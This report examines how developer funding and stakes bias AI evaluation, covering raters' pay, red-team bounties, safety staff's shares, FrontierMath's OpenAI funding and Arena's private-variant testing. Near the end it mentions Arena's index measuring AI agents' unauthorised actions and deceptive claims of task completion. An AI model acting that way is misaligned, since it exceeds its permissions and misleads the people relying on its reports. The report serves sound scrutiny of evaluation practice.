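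The largest case came in November, when the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million. *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026) reports the FTC's allegation that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain helpful words, but put lower-rated reviews with the same words through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from customers who had returned items. The complaint alleged a breach of the review rule (*Shein to Pay $100 Million to Settle US FTC Claims*, China Money Network, 2026), but the payment also covers allegations of late deliveries and false claims about cotton, so the $100 million is not for suppressing reviews alone. A court still has to approve the settlement. Shein admits no liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account (*Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission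 allegations*, D'Innocenzio, 2026).

Even if every review on Shein's site had been sincere and unpaid, the average would still have misled shoppers, just as a developer can mislead the public by publishing only its favourable evaluations.

### Does disclosure make advice more honest?

Disclosure should help in theory, because readers who know about a stake can discount what they read. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. One participant saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for estimating its value accurately. An adviser who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the participant's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high.

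Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, and those paid for high estimates suggested about $20. When the estimators knew that their advisers profited from high estimates, the advisers suggested about $24. The estimators discounted this advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, so disclosure benefited the advisers and hurt the estimators it was supposed to protect.

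Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. The estimators found it hard to ignore a number they had heard, even when they had good reason to distrust it.

Other experiments show that the harm isn't inevitable. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports that result from a different advice game. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment couldn't refuse the conflict of interest, but in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have one. When they had to disclose it, more of them avoided the conflict, and their advice became less biased. An AI evaluator that will have to publish its ties may similarly turn down a developer's money, but it can't if it has no other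 way to pay its staff.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (*The Burden of Disclosure*, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else or when people could decide in private. Readers of a published evaluation can mostly decide in private, but a regulator who meets the evaluator regularly might still feel the pressure.

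### How doctors read funding statements

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of trials of three fictitious drugs. They varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary mentioned funding from a company, the government's National Institutes of Health, or no funder.

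The doctors were much more willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. The drop was similar for good and bad trials.

If standard measures of quality don't account for the sponsorship gap, doctors have some reason to discount even a company-funded trial that looks rigorous, though some people see this as unfair to well-run trials, and it could lead doctors to ignore a useful drug. Doctors also can't work out how much to discount a trial from its funding statement, which usually names the company but doesn't say whether it chose the comparator or could have blocked publication. TranspariMED noted that many journals ask authors to disclose the sponsor's role in designing, running and publishing a study but often don't enforce this.

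Readers don't always react to disclosures. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) added funding sources and conflicts of interest to summaries that French family doctors read, and found no sign of a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal, in which expert reviewers who saw authors' disclosures rated papers about the same as reviewers who didn't. If experts reading a whole paper don't adjust for a disclosed conflict, ordinary readers of a system card probably won't adjust for one correctly.

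### Registering trials in advance

Trial registration discloses a study's plan rather than the interests of the people who run it. Investigators publicly record a trial and its main outcome before they know the results, so outsiders can tell if the results are never published or the outcome changes. The main American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 after Congress ordered its creation, and leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005.

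In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other measure of heart health, which suggests that investigators might have reported more benefits if they had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial.

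The drop is too large to be chance, but registration wasn't the only thing that changed around 2000. Patients' ordinary care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the biggest benefits. Tougher comparators don't explain the drop, because the share of trials that used a placebo hadn't changed. We also can't learn much about company sponsorship from these trials, since all of them had public funding and those with additional industry funding were no more likely to report a benefit.

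Registration also works only if someone compares the published results with the plan. In the *COMPare* project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. They found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They wrote to the journals about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

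## Do raters, red-teamers and safety staff paid by a developer judge its models differently?

Raters, red-teamers and safety staff paid by a developer probably do judge its models differently, though the best evidence comes from outside AI, in fields such as auditing and medicine. The likely bias differs by role. Raters mainly need to please a client, red-teamers' pay may depend on finding faults, and safety staff carry out much of the testing and may own shares in the developer.

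### How raters' choices train a model

The developer uses raters' choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly. If raters tend to prefer a confident tone, the main model will learn to sound confident, whether or not it is right.

Developers commonly assume that a rater's choice depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. If answer A's score is higher than answer B's by d, then

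P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−d)

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal (d = 0) and 73% when A's score is higher by 1. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

### Comparing two answers from one developer

A rater comparing two answers from the same developer has no financial reason to favour either one. Kirn Gill II, a rater quoted in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, compares results from two versions of Google's search algorithm. Even a rater who owned Google shares would gain by picking the better version.

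Pay can still affect how carefully raters work. Suppose a client pays $1 per comparison and nothing for work it rejects. A careful rater who finishes ten comparisons an hour and has 98% accepted earns $9.80. A hasty rater who finishes 20 and has 80% accepted earns $16. The hasty rater earns more until the client rejects about half of their work or stops sending them tasks because it rejects their work so often.

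Many raters earn an hourly wage instead, but their employers may set a target time for each task. AWU-CWA and TechEquity, a union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 American data workers in 2025. More than half of those with target times felt they often had too little time to do the task accurately. The median wage was $15 an hour, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time spent waiting for tasks. The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so the survey may overrepresent unhappy workers. But a 2022 study of workers in poorer countries, cited in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, also found that about 34% of their time on rating platforms was unpaid.

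Hurried raters who guess at random weaken the preferences the reward model learns. If careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, but raters guess on 30% of comparisons, A will win only 71% of the time. The estimated difference between the two answers' scores then falls from about 1.39 to 0.90. Shortcuts can do more damage than guesses because they push the scores in a consistent direction. If hurried raters pick the longer answer, for example, the model trained on those scores will learn to write needlessly long answers.

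Careless raters are hard to catch because people can legitimately prefer different answers and there is often no correct choice to check against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) suggests mixing in questions that look like the others but have a nearly certain answer, and paying a bonus to raters who do well on them. In the paper's experiments, these questions were better than a standard attention check from survey research at revealing how raters behaved.

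Bonuses for matching the developer's answers reward raters for care only if those answers are certain. On disputed questions, such as whether a refusal was too cautious, raters would earn more by guessing the developer's opinion. The developer would then be training the model on its own views while believing it had consulted independent people.

Raters are also in a weak position to object to bad instructions. SOMO, a Dutch research group, cites 2025 media reports that the contractor GlobalLogic fired people who worked on improving Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. Another contractor, Mercor, ended a Meta project that had employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor then offered workers very similar tasks at $16 an hour instead of $21.

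In a statement relayed in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, Google said its raters help measure how well its systems work, but their ratings don't directly affect its models. Even if that is true, careless ratings could mislead Google about the quality of its products.

### Comparing rival developers

Raters can favour the developer paying them when they compare rival developers' models and know which developer that is. Suppose two models are equally good, so unbiased raters would choose each half of the time. If raters treat the sponsor's answers as though they scored 0.2 higher on a log-odds scale, the sponsor wins 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 55%, of the comparisons.

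Leaderboards often express such results on the Elo scale. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a bias of d equals 400 × d/ln 10 points. For d = 0.2, that's about 35 points.

The earlier experiment with professional auditors suggests that a bias of this size is plausible. On the scale used here, the approval rates of auditors who imagined working for the company and those who imagined working for an investor differed by 0.43, so each was about 0.21 from the midpoint. But raters may feel less loyalty to a client than auditors do, especially if they work through several subcontractors and don't know who the client is.

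Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias. With 10,000 comparisons between two equally good models, chance would typically move the result only half a percentage point from 50%, so a bias that raised it to 55% would make one model look clearly better. The bias matters most when the models are close in quality. The same bias would add only about two percentage points for a model that would otherwise win 88% of comparisons.

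Hiding the developers' names from raters should remove most of this advantage. But raters may still recognise a model by its style, and models sometimes name themselves in their answers. Hiding the names also doesn't stop a sponsor from choosing questions that its own model answers well.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

The companies that supply raters depend on AI developers much more than most individual raters do. Mercor, one such company, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build large AI models, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it has a strong reason to please them.

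A developer can also own part of a supplier. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplied human ratings and other training data to several of Meta's rivals. Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

Other clients reacted within days. Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025) cites sources who said that Google intended to leave Scale, after spending about $150 million with it in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and planning to spend $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also backing away, according to the report. OpenAI's finance chief first said that it would keep working with Scale, but a few days later the company confirmed that it was phasing the work out.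 Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* that OpenAI said it had started the phase-out before Meta invested, because it needed more specialised data.

The clients feared leaks more than biased ratings. They often gave Scale confidential data and early versions of products, which could reveal to Meta what they were working on. Scale's new chief, Jason Droege, promised in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta would get no preferential access.

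The reports contain no accusation that Scale's raters marked down models from Meta's rivals. The raters had little reason to, since their pay didn't depend on Meta's success. But Meta could benefit if Scale did poor work for Google, and a client would find it hard to tell if poor work was deliberate.

Scale soon cut about 200 employees, or 14% of its staff, and 500 contractors (GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment*). It survived partly by building AI applications for businesses and governments. Its revenue rose from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025 (Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026), but this growth doesn't show that its old clients came back. Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that, by July 2026, the applications business was on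 course to overtake the data business within 18 months.

The split between Scale AI and Meta's rivals may not have been complete. In *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, Faisal (2026) wrote in December that the team losing the frontier data jobs helps improve models for AI companies including OpenAI and Google.

Google could protect itself because it knew about Meta's stake and could hire another supplier, but readers of a published comparison of two models will rarely know who owns the company that supplied the raters.

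### Fees, bounties and secrecy in red-teaming

A red-teamer on a flat fee earns the same however many faults the model has. They can therefore spend time on a difficult attack that may fail, and can easily report that an attack didn't work. But a flat fee also rewards stopping early, and a red-teamer who hopes for another contract may soften their description of the faults.

Bounties mainly reward persistence in looking for faults that are quick to find. If a developer pays $1,000 per fault, a minor fault that takes two hours to find earns the red-teamer $500 an hour. Searching for a severe one might take 200 hours with a 25% chance of success, for expected earnings of $1.25 an hour. The developer would have to offer $40,000 for the severe fault to raise that to $50 an hour.

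Red-teamers paid by bounty may report one weakness as several. The developer pays for each fault it accepts, so it has an incentive to accept fewer. If it alone decides which reports qualify, a red-teamer may avoid disputing its decisions to protect their chances of being paid for the next report. A long list of accepted faults is also little evidence of how safe the model is overall, since nobody is paid for showing that an attack fails.

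Confidentiality terms affect what the public learns. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms for organisations that assess its models before release. OpenAI offers them money or free use of its models, and payment never depends on the results. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI must approve what they publish, which it reviews for confidential information and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

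OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red-teaming, but similar terms would affect red-teamers too. Secrecy can help them find more faults, because the developer can safely show them an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. It also stops criminals from learning an attack before the developer has fixed the weakness. But red-teamers who can't publish their best findings will depend more on their reputation with developers and less on their public reputation. The developer also faces less outside pressure to fix what they found.

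Combining these terms would probably work better than using any one alone. A flat fee could pay for a planned search that includes the difficult attacks, and a bounty could reward anyone who finds what the search missed. The developer could keep the details of an attack secret until it had fixed the fault, but publish how many serious faults the red-teamers found.

### Should safety staff own shares?

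Suppose a safety employee at an AI developer holds $5 million of its shares and finds a problem that would take three months to fix. If the delay cut the company's value by 4%, the employee would lose $200,000. If a warning had a one-in-four chance of delaying the release, giving it would cost the employee an average of $50,000.

Releasing an unsafe model could also lower the share price. If an accident would halve the company's value and the delay would certainly prevent it, a shareholder who cares only about money will still prefer to release the model unless the chance of an accident is above 8%. At 8%, the expected loss from an accident (8% × 50% = 4%) equals the loss from the delay. The threshold is the same for someone with $5,000 in shares, who has less money at stake. But an accident might mostly harm people who own no shares, so a much smaller risk could justify the delay.

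Options can make the incentive stronger. If the shares trade at $100 and an employee may buy them at $80, each option would bring a profit of $20. A 4% fall in the share price cuts that profit by 20%, to $16.

AI safety researchers, including some who work for developers, have publicly debated whether people who assess risk should hold shares in their employer. Critics think nobody should stand to lose a fortune by concluding that a model is unsafe. They argue that the evidence of danger will often be ambiguous, and that even honest people can then talk themselves into the conclusion that suits them. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a particular shareholder has resisted that temptation.

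Some employees reply that they don't think about their shares when they argue for costly precautions. This isn't strong evidence, because people tend to underestimate their own bias, as the agents in the negotiation experiment did.

Employees who own shares have better arguments. Some believe that their friends, their colleagues and their wish to keep a respected job influence them far more than their shares do. Others plan to give much of the money away, perhaps to AI safety work. If safety staff had to give up their shares without compensation, talented researchers might choose better-paid work on making models more capable. Colleagues may also find a warning more persuasive when the person giving it would lose money too.

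Giving shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict, because the donor still wants the gift to be large. The worry about pay is more serious, but a company could pay its safety staff the value of the shares in cash. They would still face social pressure, but that is a poor reason to add a financial stake.

The case for paying people in cash instead of shares is strongest for the few whose assessments decide whether a model is ready for release. Anthropic thinks independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and its own senior safety staff may have more influence over a release than outsiders do. The case is weaker for a junior researcher who has little say in the decision. Shares in other AI companies also matter less, because one developer's safety staff can do little to change their value.

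### OpenAI's former exit agreements

Shares in OpenAI could once give former employees a reason to stay silent about the company. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post from 2024, describes agreements that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign since at least 2017, in which they promised never to disparage the company or reveal the terms. OpenAI threatened employees who refused to sign with the loss of shares they had already earned, or with being unable to sell them. These shares were often worth millions of dollars. The threat apparently applied only to people who left after 2019, since earlier employees had worked for a nonprofit and owned no shares.

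According to the post, more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, including some who later worked on AI policy or safety evaluations elsewhere. Several of the people originally listed in the post replied that they had never signed. Readers couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticize OpenAI was satisfied or bound by the agreement.

Former employees disagreed about how much the agreements mattered. Jacob Hilton argued that one clause was narrower than the post suggested and was meant only to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. Beth Barnes of METR had signed one but assumed it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Barnes thought ordinary confidentiality agreements and the fear of losing a developer's goodwill did more to keep critics quiet.

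Barnes had already sold all her OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict with METR's work. She would have sold them sooner, but OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and didn't let her give the shares away in the meantime. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may therefore hold an unwanted stake for years.

After the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements in 2024, the company emailed some former employees to release them. In some emails OpenAI cancelled the promise not to disparage it, while in others it said only that it didn't intend to enforce the agreement. One recipient noticed that he could now criticise OpenAI but still couldn't mention that the agreement had existed, and he had to ask for permission to talk about it. When the post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release.

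### An experiment that would measure the bias

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied a rater's financial stake in an AI developer, though such a test would be fairly simple. Liu and colleagues tested rewards for careful work, not a stake in the developer.

Researchers could randomly assign raters to work for developer A, its rival B or a university. Raters working for a developer would know that it would later choose some of them for more paid work. All raters would compare the same pairs of answers, one from A's model and one from B's, but only half of each group would see the developers' names.

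The researchers would swap the labels on a random half of the pairs shown to raters who see names, and explain this to them afterwards. If raters favoured neither name, answers labelled A would then win about half the time, even if A's model was better. If a financial stake affects raters' judgments, those hired by A should choose answers labelled A more often than the university's raters do, and those hired by B should choose them less often. These differences should mostly disappear when the names are hidden. The researchers would also include a few answers with a plain factual error, to test whether raters overlook mistakes in answers labelled with their employer's name.

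The researchers would need about 1,560 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. One person's choices tend to resemble each other, so they would need more. If the correlation between a rater's choices were 0.05, 108 raters per group judging 50 pairs each would be enough, or 648 raters across six groups. At five minutes per pair and $15 an hour, their wages would come to about $40,000.

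The results wouldn't apply directly to safety staff, whose shares may be worth far more than a rater's next contract. A developer could test whether shares affect judgment by randomly offering new safety staff either shares or cash of equal value. Each person would then assess the same evidence about a model's risks, and outsiders would compare the verdicts without knowing who held shares. However, with 25 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is close to the largest effect found among the forensic experts.

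## How has developers' money affected benchmarks and leaderboards?

Developers have paid for test questions that they could see in advance, and they have privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to enter on a public leaderboard. Either practice can make a model look better than it is. No public evidence shows that a benchmark maker changed a score to please a developer. The best-documented problems occurred on the leaderboard Arena and began before Arena sold developers anything, so fees can't fully explain them.

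### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support.

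Epoch explained the terms in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it couldn't share the questions or answers with others without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

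Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems from leaking. According to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most assumed that no developer would see their work. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had stopped Epoch from naming its funder, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them.

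OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI staff also said that they hadn't used them to guide o3's development. The second assurance matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by running the test on many early versions of a model and keeping the design changes that raise the score.

Testing several versions and reporting the highest score couldn't explain much of o3's result. A score of 25% on 300 problems has a random error of about 2.5 percentage points, so if ten versions each had an expected score of 25%, the best would score about 29% on average. Months of tuning a model for this kind of problem could add much more, and outsiders can't tell from the score alone whether that happened.

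Epoch hadn't checked the 25% figure when OpenAI announced it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. OpenAI may have given its model more computing power and better supporting software, the two tests used different selections of problems, and the released o3 wasn't the version OpenAI had tested in December. So the gap isn't evidence that o3 had learned the answers. But anyone who used the December score to predict how the released model would perform would have expected far too much.

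Epoch planned the 50 held-out problems as a check on whether OpenAI's access gave its models an advantage. A model that had memorised the solutions to the other problems should do much worse on these 50. However, OpenAI would still see the questions. With only 50 problems, the check could also reliably detect only a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points or more, so it might easily miss a smaller advantage.

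Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public. Those promises address the secrecy, but OpenAI still owns the problems and has commissioned harder ones. In this case, a developer's money bought early access to a test and temporary silence about the arrangement, though nobody has shown that either one raised o3's score.

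### Private testing on Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores on a scale like Elo, and developers often cite their rankings when they launch a model. Most voters are ordinary users who don't know which models they're judging, so they have little reason to favour a particular developer.

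Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that some developers privately tested many unreleased variants of a model and then published only the score of the variant they preferred. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the same period. They found none from academic labs.

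Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It pointed out that it had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it promised to say explicitly in a future version that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the existing policy hadn't made this clear.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

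Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, and random error gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, above the variants' true score. With two variants the excess would be about 6 points, and with 27 it would be about 20.

The score misleads readers who don't know about the other nine variants, even if the voters are honest, Arena counts their votes correctly, and the developer sensibly releases the variant that did best. As with evaluator shopping, this can happen without anyone cheating. In medicine, trial registration addresses the same problem.

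A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons instead of 50%, a difference that few users would notice, but it can move a model several places in the rankings. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Arena twice under different labels. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only statistical noise. That's correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from the noise. Each score had a standard error of about 10 points, so two copies of one model would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

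If the variants differ in quality, picking the highest scorer also helps the developer find a better model. Suppose true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest scorer of ten variants will then score about 22 points above the average variant, and about half of that lead will reflect better quality. Arena emphasises this benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models.

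The size of the effect on Arena is less clear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports in its summary of findings that testing ten variants in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. A 100-point gain from ten variants would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than random voting error would produce.

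Arena itself estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which luck alone could plausibly produce. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the random error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. Developers whose variants differ in quality can gain more, but part of that gain comes from choosing a model that voters actually prefer.

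Arena also says that the bias disappears as people vote on the released model, which is true eventually. But averaging 3,000 votes from before a model's release with 3,000 from afterwards would still leave half of the original error. Much of the publicity comes at launch, when there are few or no new votes.

Users can also prefer a variant for reasons that don't make it more useful, such as a friendlier style. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version the public could download and tightened its rules.

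### Who gets the data

Testing on Arena also gives a developer thousands of real users' questions, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Developers that ran their own models could also collect every question sent to them, while those whose models another company hosted often had to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

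Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training versions of one model on different data mixtures. When the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore shows that the data can help a model on Arena-style questions, but not how many places a developer would gain on the real leaderboard.

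Arena also disputed the figures for open models, saying that they had 40.9% of the comparisons rather than 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to almost 39%.

Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, so they had a stake in the dispute too. They disclosed this and said the study began after they noticed how rarely Arena showed one of Cohere's models. Arena countered that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four on the main leaderboard, all tested for their experiments, while Arena's total also includes models that work with images.

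Strong evidence shows that large developers got more private tests and more data than small ones, but it doesn't show that they paid for better treatment. Arena launched its first commercial product in September 2025, five months after the study period ended. It may have favoured large developers because users wanted to try their models, or because a leaderboard without the most famous models would attract few visitors.

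### Arena's new customers

Arena now sells developers detailed evaluations based on users' votes, and its customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to LMArena (2026). Its annualised revenue, which projects a short period's sales over a full year, passed $30 million in December 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that it had reached $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so a developer unhappy with its ranking could quickly cut its spending.

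Arena's investors may also have stakes in the companies whose models it ranks. Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led a further $200 million round that valued Arena at $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025.

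When it launched the paid service, LMArena promised to evaluate all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It has good reason to keep that promise because its customers compete with each other. If it moved one up the leaderboard, another would drop and might leave. The greater danger is that LMArena will avoid rules that all its big customers dislike, such as a requirement to publish every private test.

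Singh and colleagues recommended such a requirement in 2025, along with four other changes. The table compares their proposals with Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Proposal | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers receive private results and may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No fixed cap |
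| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena has made other useful changes. It now labels any privately tested model's score preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. In May 2025, LMArena applied a similar label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that wants an early listing must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model that Arena tested. But LMArena also promised in its 2025 policy to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard, while Arena's current policy mentions publishing only a fraction of its data.

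Fear of losing customers could explain why Arena still hasn't banned selective publication. But money can't be the only reason, because Arena defended private testing before it had any paying customers.

Arena's scoring choices can also affect its customers. In September 2026, it changed its score for how well AI agents respond to correction, so that agents also get credit for needing fewer corrections. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the old score had missed an advantage of the newest frontier models. The change seems reasonable, but it probably also helped some of Arena's largest customers. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. Developers' money now supports a safety ranking as well as a popularity ranking.

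### Private tests run by data sellers

Some companies that sell training data to developers also rank those developers' models. Scale AI, for example, runs leaderboards that use secret questions and its own expert raters. Meta later bought a large stake in the company.

Benchmark makers have good reason to keep their questions secret. A model trained on much of the internet may already have seen the answers to public ones. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the MATH benchmark came from contest problems available online, and MMLU partly from practice exams. Developers can also choose training data that resembles a public test, and some models do much worse when researchers slightly alter familiar school maths problems. Data sellers can avoid much of this leakage, and they already employ experts who can write difficult new questions.

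The same paper warns that these companies rank their own clients. Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while it ranked their models. A client's high rank would help advertise the seller's data, and the seller could choose questions that suit its clients' strengths. Because the questions are secret, outsiders can't easily check for this. The paper gives no evidence that Scale or any other seller has rigged a leaderboard.

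A seller could favour its clients unintentionally, because the people who write its training data may also judge the models trained on it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* tested this by using two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' raters. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two new models' answers to 805 other questions.

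GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39% of the time. Changing the judge shifted each new model's score by about 44 Elo points, nearly three times the advantage from picking the best of ten equal variants in the earlier example. The judges gained nothing from the result, so shared taste was enough to produce the difference. Human raters may show less of this bias, since a large group of people has more varied tastes than a single AI model.

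The paper suggests that sellers separate their training and evaluation staff and disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank. A back-check could also measure any bias. The seller could give an outside group a random sample of its questions and the models' answers, under a confidentiality agreement, and have people who had never worked for the seller judge the answers again. If the seller's clients did consistently worse with the new judges, the seller's own raters had probably favoured those clients. The outside group would also need to examine how the seller chose its questions, because new judges can't correct for questions that suit one client's model.

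## Who pays outside safety evaluators, and what control comes with the money or access?

Outside safety evaluators get their money from a small group of donors, companies and governments. A developer has power even over an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it controls access to its models and often decides what the evaluator may publish. METR's reviews in 2026 show that such an evaluator can still criticise a developer sharply. It's less clear whether one would do so if its verdict could stop a release.

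### The funders behind system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation responsible for it and that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations in-house. Others did the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Their funding comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The paper finds significantly more concentration than chance would produce. Some would occur even if evaluators chose funders at random. With ten evaluators each choosing one of ten funders, an average of three or four funders would have no evaluator.

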